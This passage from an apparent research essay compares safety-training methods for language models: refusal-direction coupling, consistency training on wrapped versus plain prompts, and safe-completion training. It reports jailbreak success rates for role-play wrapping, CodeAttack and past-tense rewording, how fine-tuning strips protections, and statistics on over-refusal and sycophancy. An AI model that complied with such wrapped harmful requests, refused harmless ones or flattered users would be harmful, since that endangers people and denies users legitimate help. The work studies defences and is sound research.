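| Qwen, coupled directions | 13.3 | 34.0 | 2.6 |

Coupling made both models safer and reduced their over-refusal on XSTest, without teaching them about topics or intents. This result is consistent with the rival view that the models already recognised harm and needed only to act on it, but it doesn't establish that view. The loss strengthens the signals for harm and refusal separately, with no term that depends on both, so the improvement on PAIR could come from better recognition of harm or from stronger refusal.

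The models trained on refusal examples were trained on the same prompts as the coupling method, so they are a good baseline for the attacks. They are a worse baseline for over-refusal because their training had no term to preserve answers to harmless prompts. That term had the most weight in the coupling method and may explain much of the difference in over-refusal.

CodeAttack was an exception. After coupling, its prompts still clustered with harmless ones, and its success rate fell by only 6 to 8 percentage points. Refusal has little to connect to when a model barely detects harm, so this failure, at least, seems to begin with how the model reads the request. Of the exceptions, this one best supports the map of attacks. The protection from coupling is also fragile, since fine-tuning on about 160 harmful examples removes it.

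### The same answer in different wrapping

Consistency training relies on the model's own good behaviour. Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, collected harmful requests that a model refused when they were plain and answered when they were wrapped in, for example, a role-play. One method trains the model to give the wrapped request the answer it gave to the plain one. The other trains it to have the same activations, with the loss

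L = average of ‖h(wrapped) − h(plain)‖²

where h is the residual stream at a given layer and token.

In Gemini 2.5 Flash, matching answers reduced the success rate of jailbreaks on one benchmark from 67.8 to 2.9 per cent. Across two benchmarks, the average success rate was 5.7 per cent with matched answers and 38.1 per cent with matched activations. Matching answers also made the model refuse substantially more harmless prompts that look harmful. It answered 75.5 per cent of them, compared with 88.3 per cent for the model with matched activations. Irpan and colleagues expect adding harmless examples to the training to fix this, but they left them out to compare the methods in isolation. Their tests also mixed familiar and unfamiliar jailbreaks, so it is hard to tell how far the training generalised.

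If wrapping works by making the model misread a request, training the model to have similar activations on the wrapped and unwrapped prompts should fix the problem. This helped much less than training it to give matching answers. The comparison is slightly unfair, because the researchers could match activations only over the text that ended both prompts, which might be a single token. Still, in a related experiment on sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user's mistakes, training on answers moved the two sets of activations further apart. A model can therefore learn to respond consistently without representing the two prompts more alike, which is some evidence against misreading as the main cause.

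In *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*, Gautam, Shah and colleagues (2026) extended the approach to attention patterns and to the activations inside MLP layers. Matching attention reduced jailbreaks the most on average across five models, though the difference from matching the residual stream was within the margin of error. They also tested whether training Gemma-3-27B against one problem helped with others.

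| Training | Jailbreaks that succeeded (%) | Sycophancy (untrained model = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49 | 1.00 |
| Matched answers, jailbreaks | 51 | 0.42 |
| Matched MLP activations, sycophancy | 47 | 0.04 |
| Matched answers, frustration | 87 | 0.94 |

Training on jailbreaks more than halved sycophancy but didn't reduce jailbreaks. The "frustration" training taught the model to stay calm when a user kept rejecting its answers, and the jailbreak success rate rose to 87 per cent. Gautam and colleagues suggest that the model learned to keep engaging under pressure. In these cases the model seems to have generalised a disposition, such as resisting pressure or staying helpful. Neither the composition view nor the idea of an unused harm signal would have predicted this. Gautam and colleagues checked for side effects by testing general ability, which barely changed, but those tests don't measure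 over-refusal.

Consistency training also needs someone to decide what counts as wrapping. If changing "make" to "explain the history of" counted as wrapping in the training pairs, the model would learn to refuse history questions, as under rule A.

### Judging the answer instead

The main alternative to teaching models about intent is safe-completion training, which judges the model's answer. Yuan and colleagues first teach the model to choose among a full answer, a general answer without operational details, and a refusal that offers alternatives. They then train it with a reward that combines safety and helpfulness.

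A controlled comparison used two versions of a model similar to OpenAI's o4-mini, which differed only in the method of safety training. Both were tested on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT, which another model had sorted into benign, dual-use and malicious. The safe-completion version was safer on dual-use prompts and about equally safe on the rest. Its safe answers were slightly more helpful than the other version's on benign and dual-use prompts. On malicious prompts, where it offered safe alternatives instead of a bare refusal, they scored more than a point higher for helpfulness on a four-point scale.

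Human reviewers broadly agreed. On 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour, they rated 90 per cent of the safe-completion model's answers as safe, compared with 87 per cent of the refusal-trained model's. They found the safe-completion answer more helpful 53 per cent of the time and the refusal-trained answer more helpful 30 per cent.

OpenAI's released models showed larger differences. GPT-5, trained with safe completions, was 9 percentage points safer than the refusal-trained o3 on dual-use prompts and 10 points safer on malicious ones. Graders rated the harm as moderate or high in 14.7 per cent of GPT-5's unsafe answers to biology prompts, compared with 42.7 per cent of o3's. But GPT-5 is more capable and had different training data, so the controlled pair is better evidence about the method. The two models in that pair were equally safe on the same biology prompts, and the safe-completion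 version was about half a point more helpful.

The dual-use results favour judging the output, since a model may not be able to tell from the text of a dual-use request whether answering it is safe. One of OpenAI's examples is a historical description of a bomb recipe, which is very close to what past-tense rewording produces. A model that checks its answer for usable instructions doesn't have to decide whether the user is really asking about history.

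This doesn't show that refusal-trained models combine topic and intent well. Each explanation could be right for different prompts, and a model trained on safe completions still has to interpret the request before choosing a type of response. The prompts also came from ordinary ChatGPT use, so the study provides little evidence about unfamiliar jailbreaks.

### Combinations left out of training

All these methods change several things at once, and none controls which pairings of topic and intent the model sees. Researchers who study composition in other tasks have a standard test that controls which combinations appear in training. *Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization* (2026) defines it as testing on examples whose parts all appear in training but whose combination does not. For example, a model might learn "jump twice" and "turn left" in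 separate commands and then be tested on "jump twice and turn left".

No published experiment seems to apply this test to refusal by holding out specific pairings of topic and intent. Some designs come close. *Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas* (2026) describes training models on 500 harassment prompts, screened to exclude anything about chemical or biological harm, and then testing whether they refuse requests about those harms. This holds out a whole topic, so a model could pass by becoming more cautious in general, without combining topic and intent.

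*What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?* (2024) builds artificial requests from an "operator" and an "operand", which correspond closely to intent and topic. In its examples, which are almost the same as the toy model's, designing a bomb is unsafe, while designing a cycle and giving the history of bombs are safe. Such data would suit testing on held-out pairs, because the experimenter chooses which pairs the model sees in training. But some operators in this dataset appear in unsafe requests more often than others, so a model could get many answers right from the operator alone.

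A proper test would leave some harmful and some harmless pairings out of refusal training. Suppose a model learns to refuse requests to make bombs and other weapons, and to answer questions about the history of bombs and how to detect nerve agents. The experimenter then asks two questions left out of training, how to make a nerve agent and what the history of nerve agents is. A model that combines topic and intent should refuse the first and answer the second, while one that follows rule A would treat them alike. A model that depends on signals for particular pairs, like Haiku's "make a bomb" features, might answer both unless pretraining had already given it a signal for making nerve agents. Artificial requests would remove that uncertainty, and they could include reversals like the poison and antidote.
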